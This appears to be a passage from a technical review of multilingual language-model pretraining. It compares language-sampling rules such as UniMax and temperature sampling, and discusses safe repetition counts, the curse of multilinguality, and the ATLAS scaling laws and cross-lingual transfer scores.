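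The UniMax models also had the best average translation scores at all three sizes after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples per language pair. They did better on most pairs, especially when translating into languages other than English. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), by another team, also reports higher scores for UniMax than for temperature sampling, but only by 58.24 to 58.11 on one multilingual test and 18.11 to 17.86 on another.

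English made up 47.7% of training under natural shares and about 1% under UniMax, yet the 13-billion-parameter model's English score fell only from 79.1 to 78.1. Chung and colleagues attribute this to transfer from the other languages. Another likely reason is that they fine-tuned every model on TyDi QA questions before testing it, which would hide some gaps left by pretraining. They also pretrained the models to fill in missing passages rather than predict the next token.

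### How much repetition is safe

The choice of cap for UniMax depends on how much harm repetition does. In an early experiment, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) drew 10% of a model's training tokens from a small repeated subset and kept the other 90% unique. Chung and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times can do as much harm as halving the model's size. If the same holds for languages, repeating Yoruba text too often could make the model worse at French.

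Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler case, in which the model repeats its entire corpus. They found that four epochs were almost as good as fresh text, that further epochs brought worthwhile gains up to about 16, and that gains ended at around 40. Many developers took four as a practical limit, but in a multilingual mixture a small language is only a small part of the text, and the rest is mostly fresh.

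In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested this case at Apple in more than 2,000 training runs. They limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, mixed it with practically unlimited English, and varied the German share. They repeated the experiment with French and Swahili. Loss on unseen German was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German text, depending on the amount of German, the model's size and the length of training. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both shares meant roughly 20 passes.

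Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. If a language has D tokens and the model passes over them r times, they are worth

$$D_T = D\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens, where r₁ is a number fitted to the experiments. With an r₁ of 10, chosen here for illustration, the smallest language in the example above would be worth 3.6 billion fresh tokens after four passes and 9.9 billion after 23. It could never be worth more than 11 billion. So the last 19 passes still help in this example, but each adds much less than the first few. The full formula also counts the fresh English text and adds a penalty for a large German share, so the predicted loss rises again if that share is too high. ATLAS, a set of scaling laws for multilingual models, has its own formula for repeated data.

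The formula is useful but imprecise. In the median case, using its recommended share would waste 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by trial, while using a formula that ignores repetition would waste 88%.

These experiments also help in choosing how strictly to filter when a stricter filter means more repetition. Sedova and colleagues compared a tiny set of English text from the top 1% by quality score with a larger set from the rest of the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the tiny set and 2.33 with the larger one. A small language would probably also do better with a looser filter than with many passes over its best pages, although nobody has tested this directly.

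A number of passes that is safe for a small model may be too many for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on text that was 80% drawn from a 100-million-token collection. When that collection was mathematical text, 16 passes worked better than 8 at 50 million parameters, but at 520 million, 8 passes worked clearly better than 16, despite half as much training. In contrast, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size.

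The two results are compatible because the experiments scale training differently. Li and colleagues reproduced both trends. Larger models tolerated less repetition when the team fixed the total number of training tokens, but slightly more when the team increased it in proportion to model size, as developers usually do.

Their best results came with far fewer passes than Apple's, about five for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. But their scarce text made up at least a fortieth of the training budget even before repetition, compared with about a thousandth in Apple's run with 50 million German tokens and the 539-million-parameter model. Apple's run is closer to the situation of a small language, so I would give its figure more weight here.

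A cap of four passes therefore looks cautious for a language with a small share of training, which may well do better with ten or more. But Apple's language experiments stopped at 539 million parameters, and their best repetition counts minimise the loss in the repeated language alone. A developer can't use them to work out how much repetition is safe for the other languages in a very large model.

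### Where the rules stand

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says its method of balancing languages was "inspired by" the UniMax paper, but gives neither the cap nor the resulting shares. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention language balancing but describes the model's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, so Gemma 4 probably uses a related rule, though this is a guess.

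*Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes continued training of existing models using a modified UniMax with a cap of six epochs. Training passed over the Swedish and Persian data once, Finnish about 1.8 times, Estonian 4.5 times and every other language six times. Caps are also common outside multilingual work. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the OLMo 3 developers capped repetition at four to seven passes for each kind of text, and the Phi-4 developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

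Temperature sampling remains common in research. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses mT5's exponent of 0.3 for up to 200 languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers in 11 languages, uses a temperature of 1.21, which lowers the English share from 94.3% to 89.7%. That value was chosen to match the share of English in Llama 2, so its use is not evidence that 1.21 is a good temperature.

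Small trial runs can easily mislead a developer choosing between these rules. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a trial with the same shares as the full run repeats scarce text far less often. In the three-language example, a trial on 3 billion tokens at T = 3.33 would use less than a quarter of the smallest language's text. The full run would go through all of that text 23 times, so the harm from repetition would not show up in the trial.

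The least favourable evidence for UniMax comes from Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that supports 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Before the main training, its developers tested four rules for setting language shares on Wikipedia text, using about 50 billion training tokens for each. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the results as perplexity, the exponential of the validation loss, so lower is better.

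| Language | Natural shares | T = 1.43 | T = 3.33 | UniMax, cap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| Telugu | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

UniMax did worse than a temperature of 3.33 in all seven languages, and worse than natural shares in every language but Arabic. Wikipedia's small size may explain much of this. Even natural shares probably repeated every language several times, so a cap of six passes left little room to raise Telugu's share. The higher temperature could repeat Telugu more often, and Telugu improved, which fits Apple's finding that small languages can benefit from more than a few passes. Results might well differ on a large web corpus.

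The developers kept natural shares because they cared most about English and Russian, but they raised the share of English from about 37% in the first stage of the main training to about 70% later. Their model caught up in English with a model trained on over 70% English throughout, and it stayed ahead in the other languages.

### Whether equal shares are the right goal

Chung and colleagues themselves raise the objection that UniMax treats all languages as equally important, however many speakers each has. They divided each language's share of mT5's training by its share of the world's native speakers. The ratios ranged from one seventh to more than 900, where 1 is a proportional share. The five most underrepresented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi.

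Their figures for a newer version of mC4 show what UniMax does for some of these languages, with the full budget and a cap of one epoch:

| Language | Natural share (%) | Share at T = 3.33 (%) | Share under UniMax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.58 | 5.75 | 3.22 |
| Chinese | 1.93 | 2.21 | 3.22 |
| Greek | 0.58 | 1.54 | 3.22 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Punjabi | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
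| Yoruba | under 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Chinese gets a larger share under UniMax than under mT5's rule, but Greek gets the same share as Chinese with roughly a hundredth of the speakers. Bengali, Punjabi and Yoruba all get less than under mT5's rule, because they have too little text to fill an equal share. A cap of four would raise Punjabi and Yoruba about fourfold, still well below their shares at T = 3.33. UniMax mainly benefits languages with a fair amount of text, many of them European.

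Equal shares don't necessarily give the best total performance either. Suppose the loss in every language falls with its training tokens t along the same curve, A·t^(−α), and no language affects another. If a developer gives each language a weight w and wants the lowest weighted total loss, the best shares are proportional to

$$w^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With equal weights, this means equal shares. If the weights are numbers of speakers and α is 0.3, a language with 100 times as many speakers should get about 35 times as many tokens. Both results are approximate, because small languages have limited text and training on one language improves performance on related ones. The calculation shows that the best shares depend on whose performance the developer wants to improve, and the developer cannot make that choice by running sampling experiments.

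Gamayun's results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Compared with natural shares, a temperature of 1.43 raised English perplexity by about 1% and lowered Telugu perplexity by 8%. A temperature of 3.33 raised English perplexity by 14% and lowered Telugu perplexity by 17%. With all seven languages weighted equally, a temperature of 1.43 gave the lowest average loss of the four rules, but only by a small margin and only on Wikipedia text.

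## Varying the share of English and the number of languages: the EPFL experiments

How much a developer loses by raising one language's share depends on how the languages affect each other. Training on text in one language can help a model learn another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer, or make it worse at the other, which they call interference. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters to measure both effects. They varied the share of English, the choice of main supporting language, the order in which languages entered training, and the number of languages.

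### Where the curse of multilinguality comes from

The term comes from work on XLM-R, a model Facebook released in 2019. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages. They tested them on XNLI, in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell, and the 100-language model scored 67.7%, compared with 71.8% for the 7-language model.

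Conneau and colleagues' explanation was that each language gets less of the model's capacity as the number of languages grows. When they widened the network, a 30-language model matched the 7-language one. An even wider 100-language model still lagged behind, which they attributed to keeping the vocabulary the same size.

In a training run of fixed length, adding languages also leaves less text for each one. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022) removed this effect by keeping the number of training examples per language constant. Models that shared all their parameters still got worse as languages were added, so lack of text can't be the whole explanation. Models with some separate parameters for each language did not get worse.

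Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the effect in 252 languages with more than 10,000 small models. They gave a model between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a target language, then added text from ten other languages without removing any of the target's. They expressed the result as the change in target-language text that would have had the same effect:

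- For a language with 1 million tokens, adding similar languages was worth up to 33% more text, and adding dissimilar ones up to 22%.
- For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages was like losing 63% of its own text in the largest models, and 88% in the smallest.

Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages may not be the best choice for any of those languages. But their largest models had only 45 million parameters, and they acknowledged that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity. The EPFL models are roughly 25 to 65 times as large.

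### How much English is too much

Foroutan and colleagues first trained models on 30 languages from mC4, dividing the non-English text by temperature sampling at 3.3. They varied the English share in two ways. In one set of runs the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. In the other, the non-English text stayed at about 90 billion tokens and English came on top, which lengthened training to as much as 225 billion tokens. Swahili shows the difference:

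| English share | English tokens, fixed total (billion) | Swahili tokens, fixed total (billion) | English tokens, fixed non-English text (billion) | Swahili tokens, fixed non-English text (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0.90 | 22 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 40 | 0.67 | 59 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 58 | 0.43 | 134 | 1.00 |

When the total amount of training text was fixed, the average loss in the non-English languages stayed about level until English reached 40% of the text, then rose. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, the loss stayed about level even at 60% English. The pattern was similar at both model sizes.

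The runs with a fixed total number of tokens are useful to a developer who must divide a set amount of training between languages. They don't show whether the harm above 40% English came from the English text itself or from the shortage of other text. The runs with a fixed amount of non-English text isolate the effect of English, and they suggest that the shortage caused the harm. They are also the better guide for a developer who has already used all the good Swahili text available and wonders whether more English would do damage. Apparently it wouldn't, but it would require more training. The run with 60% English used twice as many tokens as the one with 20%.

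The other languages' loss stayed level as the share of English rose from zero to 40%, although this removed two fifths of their text and should have raised their loss somewhat. Transfer from English probably made up for part of the removed text.

Benchmark scores in the other languages did not fall even where the loss rose, but this is only weakly reassuring because models this small can score close to chance. In the later experiments on the number of languages, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at most 31% on the English part of a multilingual MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

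Foroutan and colleagues also claim the reverse, that more text in other languages does not harm English if there is enough English. The evidence for this is weaker, because neither set of runs adds other languages while holding the amount of English constant. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* reports such a comparison, using two 750-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. The model trained on English and three other languages predicted English worse than the English-only model, although it was trained on as much English. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow.

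### English or Russian as the supporting language

A developer who wants a good Ukrainian or Kazakh model has to choose which larger language to include in the training data. Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as the main supporting language for 13 languages that are Slavic, use the Cyrillic script, or both. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied the supporting language's share of the data.

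English and Russian did about equally well as supporting languages up to a share of 50%. From 60%, when little text remained for the other languages, Russian did slightly better. Dividing the supporting share equally between the two gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English contributes breadth and Russian similarity.

The token counts in their appendix make these results hard to interpret. The runs with English as the main supporting language also contained a lot of Russian, and vice versa. The 13 languages also received different amounts of text. With a supporting share of 40%, the mixtures looked like this:

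| Main supporting language | English share | Russian share | Polish tokens (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 13% | 7.9 |
| Russian | 18% | 40% | 7.1 |
| Both equally | 20% | 20% | 10.2 |

The amount of text in the other 12 languages varied in the same proportions as in Polish. With both supporting languages, the 13 languages had 28% more text than with English alone and 43% more than with Russian alone, which could easily account for the lower loss. Russian matched English even though its runs had about 10% less text in the 13 languages, so it may be a somewhat better supporting language than the results suggest.

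The experiment shows that English is a reasonable choice even for languages not closely related to it. Longpre and colleagues found something similar in a much larger set of language pairs, where English was among the five most helpful partner languages for 19 of 30. They also found that sharing a script or a language family clearly helps.

### Introducing languages in stages

If languages compete for capacity, it might help to let the model learn a few of them well before adding the rest. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models and four schedules:

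- All languages from the beginning.
- Only English for the first quarter of training, then all languages.
- Only English for the first quarter, then English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the second quarter, then all languages.
- Those four languages for the first quarter, then all languages.

Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones jumped and then recovered. By the end, the non-English languages reached about the same loss under every schedule. English did better when it was introduced early, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of English in those runs. They conclude that introducing languages in stages changes the course of training but not its result.

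Staging may work better than this suggests. In the three-phase schedule, most languages were absent for the first half of training. If the final phase used the same mixture as the baseline, the model saw only half as much text in those languages as the baseline did. It still reached a similar loss on them, and it improved on English. This may be because text seen late in training has more influence on the finished model.

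Gamayun's more favourable result with two stages doesn't contradict this, because its training data included all 12 languages from the start. Its second stage also cut the lower-quality mC4 text from 64% of the mixture to 16%, so better text may explain part of the gain. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, also varied the languages' shares without holding any back, making the shares more equal at the beginning and end of training.

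### From 25 to 400 languages

Foroutan and colleagues tested the curse of multilinguality by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in FineWeb2, divided either by their natural shares or by sampling at a temperature of 3.3. The benchmark scores are averages over English tests, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

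| Languages besides English | English loss, natural shares | English loss, T = 3.3 | English benchmarks, natural shares (%) | English benchmarks, T = 3.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Under natural shares, models performed as well in English with 400 languages as with 25, and the average loss in the other languages hardly changed. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages does not cause the curse of multilinguality. They attribute it to limited model capacity and to mixtures that give too much weight to noisy text from small languages.

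The natural-share runs are a very mild test of this, though. Their appendix shows how the 60 billion non-English tokens were divided in the 400-language models:

| Languages by size | Natural shares (billion tokens) | T = 3.3 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 54.97 | 22.07 |
| 26 to 50 | 4.25 | 10.96 |
| 51 to 100 | 0.76 | 10.44 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.09 | 8.99 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.01 | 7.62 |

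Going from 100 to 400 languages changed only about 0.1% of the training text. The smallest 200 languages had around 50,000 tokens each, about as much as a short book. A model can't learn much of a language from that, and so little text could hardly harm English. These runs show that adding hundreds of languages does almost no harm if the model barely trains on them.

The temperature sampling runs are the better test of adding languages, because the added languages took up a large part of training. English loss rose with each increase in the number of languages, by 0.032 in total. This rise is small but probably not noise, since the loss varied by only 0.004 across all five runs under natural shares. Loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1.

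The benchmark averages understate the decline in English. One of the nine tests, PAWS-X, involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so guessing gives about 50%. Its scores varied between 44% and 56% from run to run with no pattern. Without PAWS-X, the average under temperature sampling falls from 42.9% with 25 languages to 40.4% with 400, and seven of the eight remaining tests get worse. Under natural shares, the average is 50.3% with 25 languages and 50.2% with 400.

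Every run had 40 billion tokens of English, so performance on English did not get worse for lack of English text. Foroutan and colleagues argue that English benefits from large languages such as German and French, which lose text when smaller ones are added. To support this, they trained models on no English, and these predicted English better when more of their text came from the 25 largest languages. Performance on English correlated slightly more with the share of Slavic text (0.85) than with that of Germanic text (0.81), although English is Germanic. The shares of the large languages rose and fell together in these runs, so the correlations can't show which of them helped.

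The gap between the two benchmark columns is harder to explain. With 25 languages, the two models were trained on the same amount of English and had the same English loss, yet one scored 7 points higher. If transfer from German and French caused the gap, it should have improved the loss as well. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, so it's safer to compare scores within a column than across columns.

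Foroutan and colleagues also ran a version in which the earlier languages kept all their text at each increase in the number of languages, for example from 25 to 50. Under temperature sampling, this reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. So the harm in the main runs came partly from having less text per language and partly from the added languages themselves.

The EPFL researchers attribute the remaining harm to low-quality text. This is plausible because much of FineWeb2's text in small languages is mislabelled. But they did not train on a cleaned version for comparison, and limited model capacity would explain the result equally well.

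### Why studies of the curse disagree

Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for quite different experiments. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. These differed in whether total training stayed fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the scores covered all languages or only the ten largest. Performance clearly declined in four set-ups. The others mostly kept the amount of text high for the languages being tested, as the EPFL runs with natural shares did.

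Bafna and colleagues also prove that there is no fundamental barrier to representing many languages. A model represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and they show that the length of this list needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In their construction, one part of the list holds the meaning, and about 30 extra numbers are enough to mark which of 7,000 languages the text is in. The proof assumes that all languages express the same set of meanings, and it leaves out the parameters a model needs to learn each language's words and grammar, so a real model could still run out of capacity.

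There is also evidence from other kinds of models that adding languages can reduce performance. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance was about 40% below its peak when the data grew with the number of languages, and 52% below when the total amount of data was fixed. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), models that read text as images got worse as languages were added, even with the same data and compute per language, but a larger model more than made up for the loss.

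By contrast, *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) found no significant decline when the number of languages rose from one to four, with 515 billion training tokens each time. All the text came from one English source, so adding languages did not add noisier text. But this was an easy case, because all four were large European languages.

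The EPFL results fit between these findings. They are strong evidence that a model with a few billion parameters can be trained on 40% English without much harm to its performance in other large languages. They provide much less evidence on whether it can learn 400 languages well. Foroutan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than frontier models and that they did not study post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They also used an existing tokenizer, which may reduce performance in languages with little text.

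## ATLAS: scaling laws that predict the cost of adding languages

The EPFL researchers measured a few mixtures at two model sizes. A developer planning a larger model with other languages would want to predict the loss in each language before training starts. A scaling law is a formula for making such predictions, fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. ATLAS is the largest public attempt to fit one for multilingual models. Longpre and colleagues, mostly at Google and American universities, ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using text from MADLAD-400, a Common Crawl corpus in more than 400 languages.

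### From tokens to effective data

The standard law for a model trained on one kind of text is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to their runs.

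For English-only models, Longpre and colleagues found E = 0.67, A ≈ 483, B ≈ 3,830 and an exponent of 0.41 in both terms. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would then have a loss of 0.67 + 0.10 + 0.23 = 1.00. Doubling the model's size would lower the loss by about 0.02, and doubling the text by about 0.06. (They adjust the loss so that it depends less on the tokenizer, which makes languages easier to compare.)

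In a multilingual model it isn't obvious what D should be. If it counts only Catalan tokens, the law ignores any help that Catalan gets from Spanish. If it counts all tokens, a Chinese token is worth as much to Catalan as a Catalan one. ATLAS replaces D with a quantity called effective data,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

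D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, here Catalan. The sum covers three other languages, each with its own fitted weight τ, and the last term covers everything else. Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Catalan, 20 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.2, and 70 billion of other text with a weight of 0.01. Ignoring repetition, Catalan has 10 + 4 + 0.7 = 14.7 billion effective tokens. Longpre and colleagues chose the three languages that most often accompanied the target in their mixtures, which worked better than choosing the ones they expected to help most.

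S is a discount for repeated text. It uses the same curve as Sedova and colleagues, with 1/λ in place of their r₁, so a higher λ means that repeats lose value faster. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) introduced the curve and gives an example in which each repeat keeps 75% of the value of the one before. In that case λ is 1/3, and repeated text can never be worth more than four times its unique amount. With this λ, five passes over the 770 million Swahili tokens in MADLAD-400 would be worth about 2.5 billion fresh tokens, and endless passes about 3.1 billion.

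ATLAS uses the same λ for models of every size, which is probably too simple. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the harm from repetition depends on (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the amount of unique text. By that measure, five passes hurt an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as 17 passes on the same text hurt a 2-billion-parameter model.

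The individual constants in ATLAS also call for some caution because they change with the tokenizer. The exponent for English-only models rises from 0.41 with an English tokenizer to 0.63 with a multilingual one, while the exponent for French falls from 0.64 to 0.45. Each fit also uses one exponent for both the model-size and data terms. This alone makes the best model size grow in proportion to the data in every language, at least until text starts to repeat. It may explain why the best combinations of model size and data form nearly parallel lines on the charts, which Longpre and colleagues take as evidence that languages scale in similar ways.

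### Whether language families are independent

An earlier law avoids the question of which languages help which. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, assume that the loss of a language family depends on that family's own share of training, p, and not on how the other families divide the rest:

$$L = \left(E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) p^{-\gamma}.$$

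Here D is the total number of training tokens, and each language family has its own constants. He and colleagues fitted the law to more than 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 languages in five families. The exponent γ was lowest for the Germanic languages, at 0.068, and highest for the languages of India, at 0.131. Halving a family's share therefore raises its loss by about 5% for the Germanic languages and about 10% for the languages of India.

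They tested the assumption by holding Romance languages at 20% or 50% of the training data and varying the split of the rest between Germanic and Slavic languages. The loss on Romance languages hardly changed. When they split Indian languages between two groups, adding more text for one group clearly helped the other.

The law is easy to apply because γ stayed the same at every model size, so a developer can use small models to work out each language family's share of the training data. If each family's loss is measured relative to what the family would achieve alone, and all families count equally, the best shares are roughly proportional to γ. He and colleagues gave the Indian languages about 30% and the Germanic ones about 13%. In their largest model, these shares gave a total relative loss of 5.904, only 0.7% lower than the 5.946 from equal shares.

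Longpre and colleagues compared their law with this one and with the standard law. They measured fit by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. To test each law on unseen mixtures, they fitted it to models trained on one language, two languages or a UniMax mixture, then predicted the results of all the other mixtures.

| Law | R² on a random fifth of the data | R² on held-out model sizes, including the largest | R² on unseen mixtures |
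|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with all other text as one term | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with three languages separate | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Treating the other languages as a single group makes predictions much better for large models but barely improves them for new mixtures. The improvement to 0.82 comes from giving three languages their own weights, so the choice of languages that accompany the target matters. The comparison is slightly unfair to He and colleagues, who designed their law for language families rather than single languages.

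Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence against independence in *ShapleyLaw*. They trained two models with 684 million parameters, each on 50% Chinese. The rest of the data was 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese for one model, and the reverse for the other. Neither language belongs to the same family as Chinese, so the family law predicts equal results, but the model with more Japanese was much better at Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share a lot of written vocabulary. The tests by He and colleagues could not have revealed this effect because their data included no Japanese.

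Cao and colleagues measure transfer with the Shapley value, from game theory. A language's value is the average improvement in the target language when it is added to every possible combination of the others. An exact calculation for ten languages would require 1,023 models, so they approximate it from a single run. Across six languages, the pattern of transfer was almost the same at 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.99 even after excluding each language's effect on itself.

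They also tested the mixtures each law recommends, by calculating its best shares for ten languages and training a 243-million-parameter model on the result. The total loss across the ten languages was 24.44 with equal shares, 24.11 with their own law and 25.35 with ATLAS, which had assigned 51% of training to Japanese and Korean and 1.5% to English. A competing team ran this comparison at one small scale, so it may not show ATLAS at its best. Still, a law that predicts losses well can recommend a poor mixture, and equal shares are hard to improve on when every language has enough text.

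### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also scored how much one language helps another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on d = 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its loss. They then trained the same kind of model on half target language and half source language, and counted the tokens, d_bi, that it needed to reach that loss. The transfer score is

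$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d}.$$

If the source language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If the model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the source language interferes with learning the target language.

The full matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations of source and target. English is most often among the five best sources for the 30 languages in the main analysis, followed by French (for 16 of them), Spanish (13) and, more surprisingly, Hebrew (11). Many results are what a linguist would expect. In a January 2026 summary, Longpre and colleagues report that Norwegian benefits most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew.

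A shared script helps more than a shared language family, though both have an effect. Pairs with the same script score −0.23 on average, which means the bilingual model needs about 12% more text in the target language than the single-language model does. Pairs with different scripts average −0.39, which means about 20% more text. Even with a shared script, the second language is usually a mild hindrance. Larger models have better scores, mainly because languages that interfere with each other in a small model do so less in a big one.

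Transfer often runs in only one direction. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B is almost unrelated to how much B helps A (correlation −0.11). Pairs that share both script and family are the exception. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not. *Interference Matrix* (2025) reports that interference in encoder models, which process text but don't generate it, is also one-sided and follows script more clearly than family.

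Most of the scores in the ATLAS matrix are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 or 90 pairs directly (they give both figures), all among ten large languages. For the rest, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in all the others. A statistical model then converted these changes into transfer scores. In cross-validation on the measured pairs, its predictions had an R² of 0.85.

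That is a good result for pairs like German and Portuguese, but it is little evidence about small languages, because none of the measured pairs includes one. Urdu and Pashto, for example, appear to interfere with every other language in the matrix, which could reflect the languages themselves, the poor quality of their web text, or an error in the estimate. Developers can look up the scores in MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), a free data file, but for a small language they should use them only to shortlist languages to test.

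### The cost of four times as many languages

To measure the curse of multilinguality, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for every language. They added the number of languages, K, to the standard law:

$$L = E + K^{\phi}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + K^{\psi}\,\frac{B}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

D_t is again the amount of text in one language. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the standard law. The exponent φ, fitted at 0.11, describes how much harder it becomes to fit everything into the model as languages are added. The exponent ψ, fitted at −0.04, describes how the amount of text needed in each language changes. The negative value means that each language needs slightly less text when the model also trains on others.

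If a developer goes from K to 4K languages and changes nothing else about the model's size or the text per language, the capacity term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or 16%. The data term shrinks by about 5%. The cheapest way to get back to the old loss is to bring each term back to its old value, which for r times as many languages means

$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D'_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{total}}} = r^{\,1+\psi/\beta}.$$

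| Increase in languages | Model size | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 17% less | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 32% less | 3.8 times |
| 16 times | 2.0 times | 7.5 times | 53% less | 14.7 times |

For example, a model might have 2 billion parameters and be trained on 400 billion tokens in ten languages, or 40 billion per language. To perform as well in 40 languages, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and about 1,100 billion tokens, or 27 billion per language.

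Training four separate ten-language models would take four times the original compute, so a single model for all 40 languages saves only about 4%. It is also 40% larger than each of the four, so it takes more compute to run. The main advantages of a single model are therefore the convenience of having only one and its lower need for text, which matters a great deal when no more text is available in a language.

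The saving in text is the least certain part of the result because it depends on a very small exponent. If ψ were −0.02 instead of −0.04, quadrupling the number of languages would reduce the text needed per language by 17% instead of 32%. The law also agrees poorly with the transfer scores. It predicts almost no net effect for two languages in a well-balanced model, but the average pair in the matrix does worse. One likely reason is that the matrix includes many distant pairs, while the smaller mixtures used to fit the law consist mainly of large European and Asian languages.

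A steady average loss can also hide declines in individual languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* reports a case where the average loss returned to its old level after new languages were added, but many of the original languages were still worse off. A developer who follows the table should check each language separately.

### Adapting a multilingual model or starting from scratch

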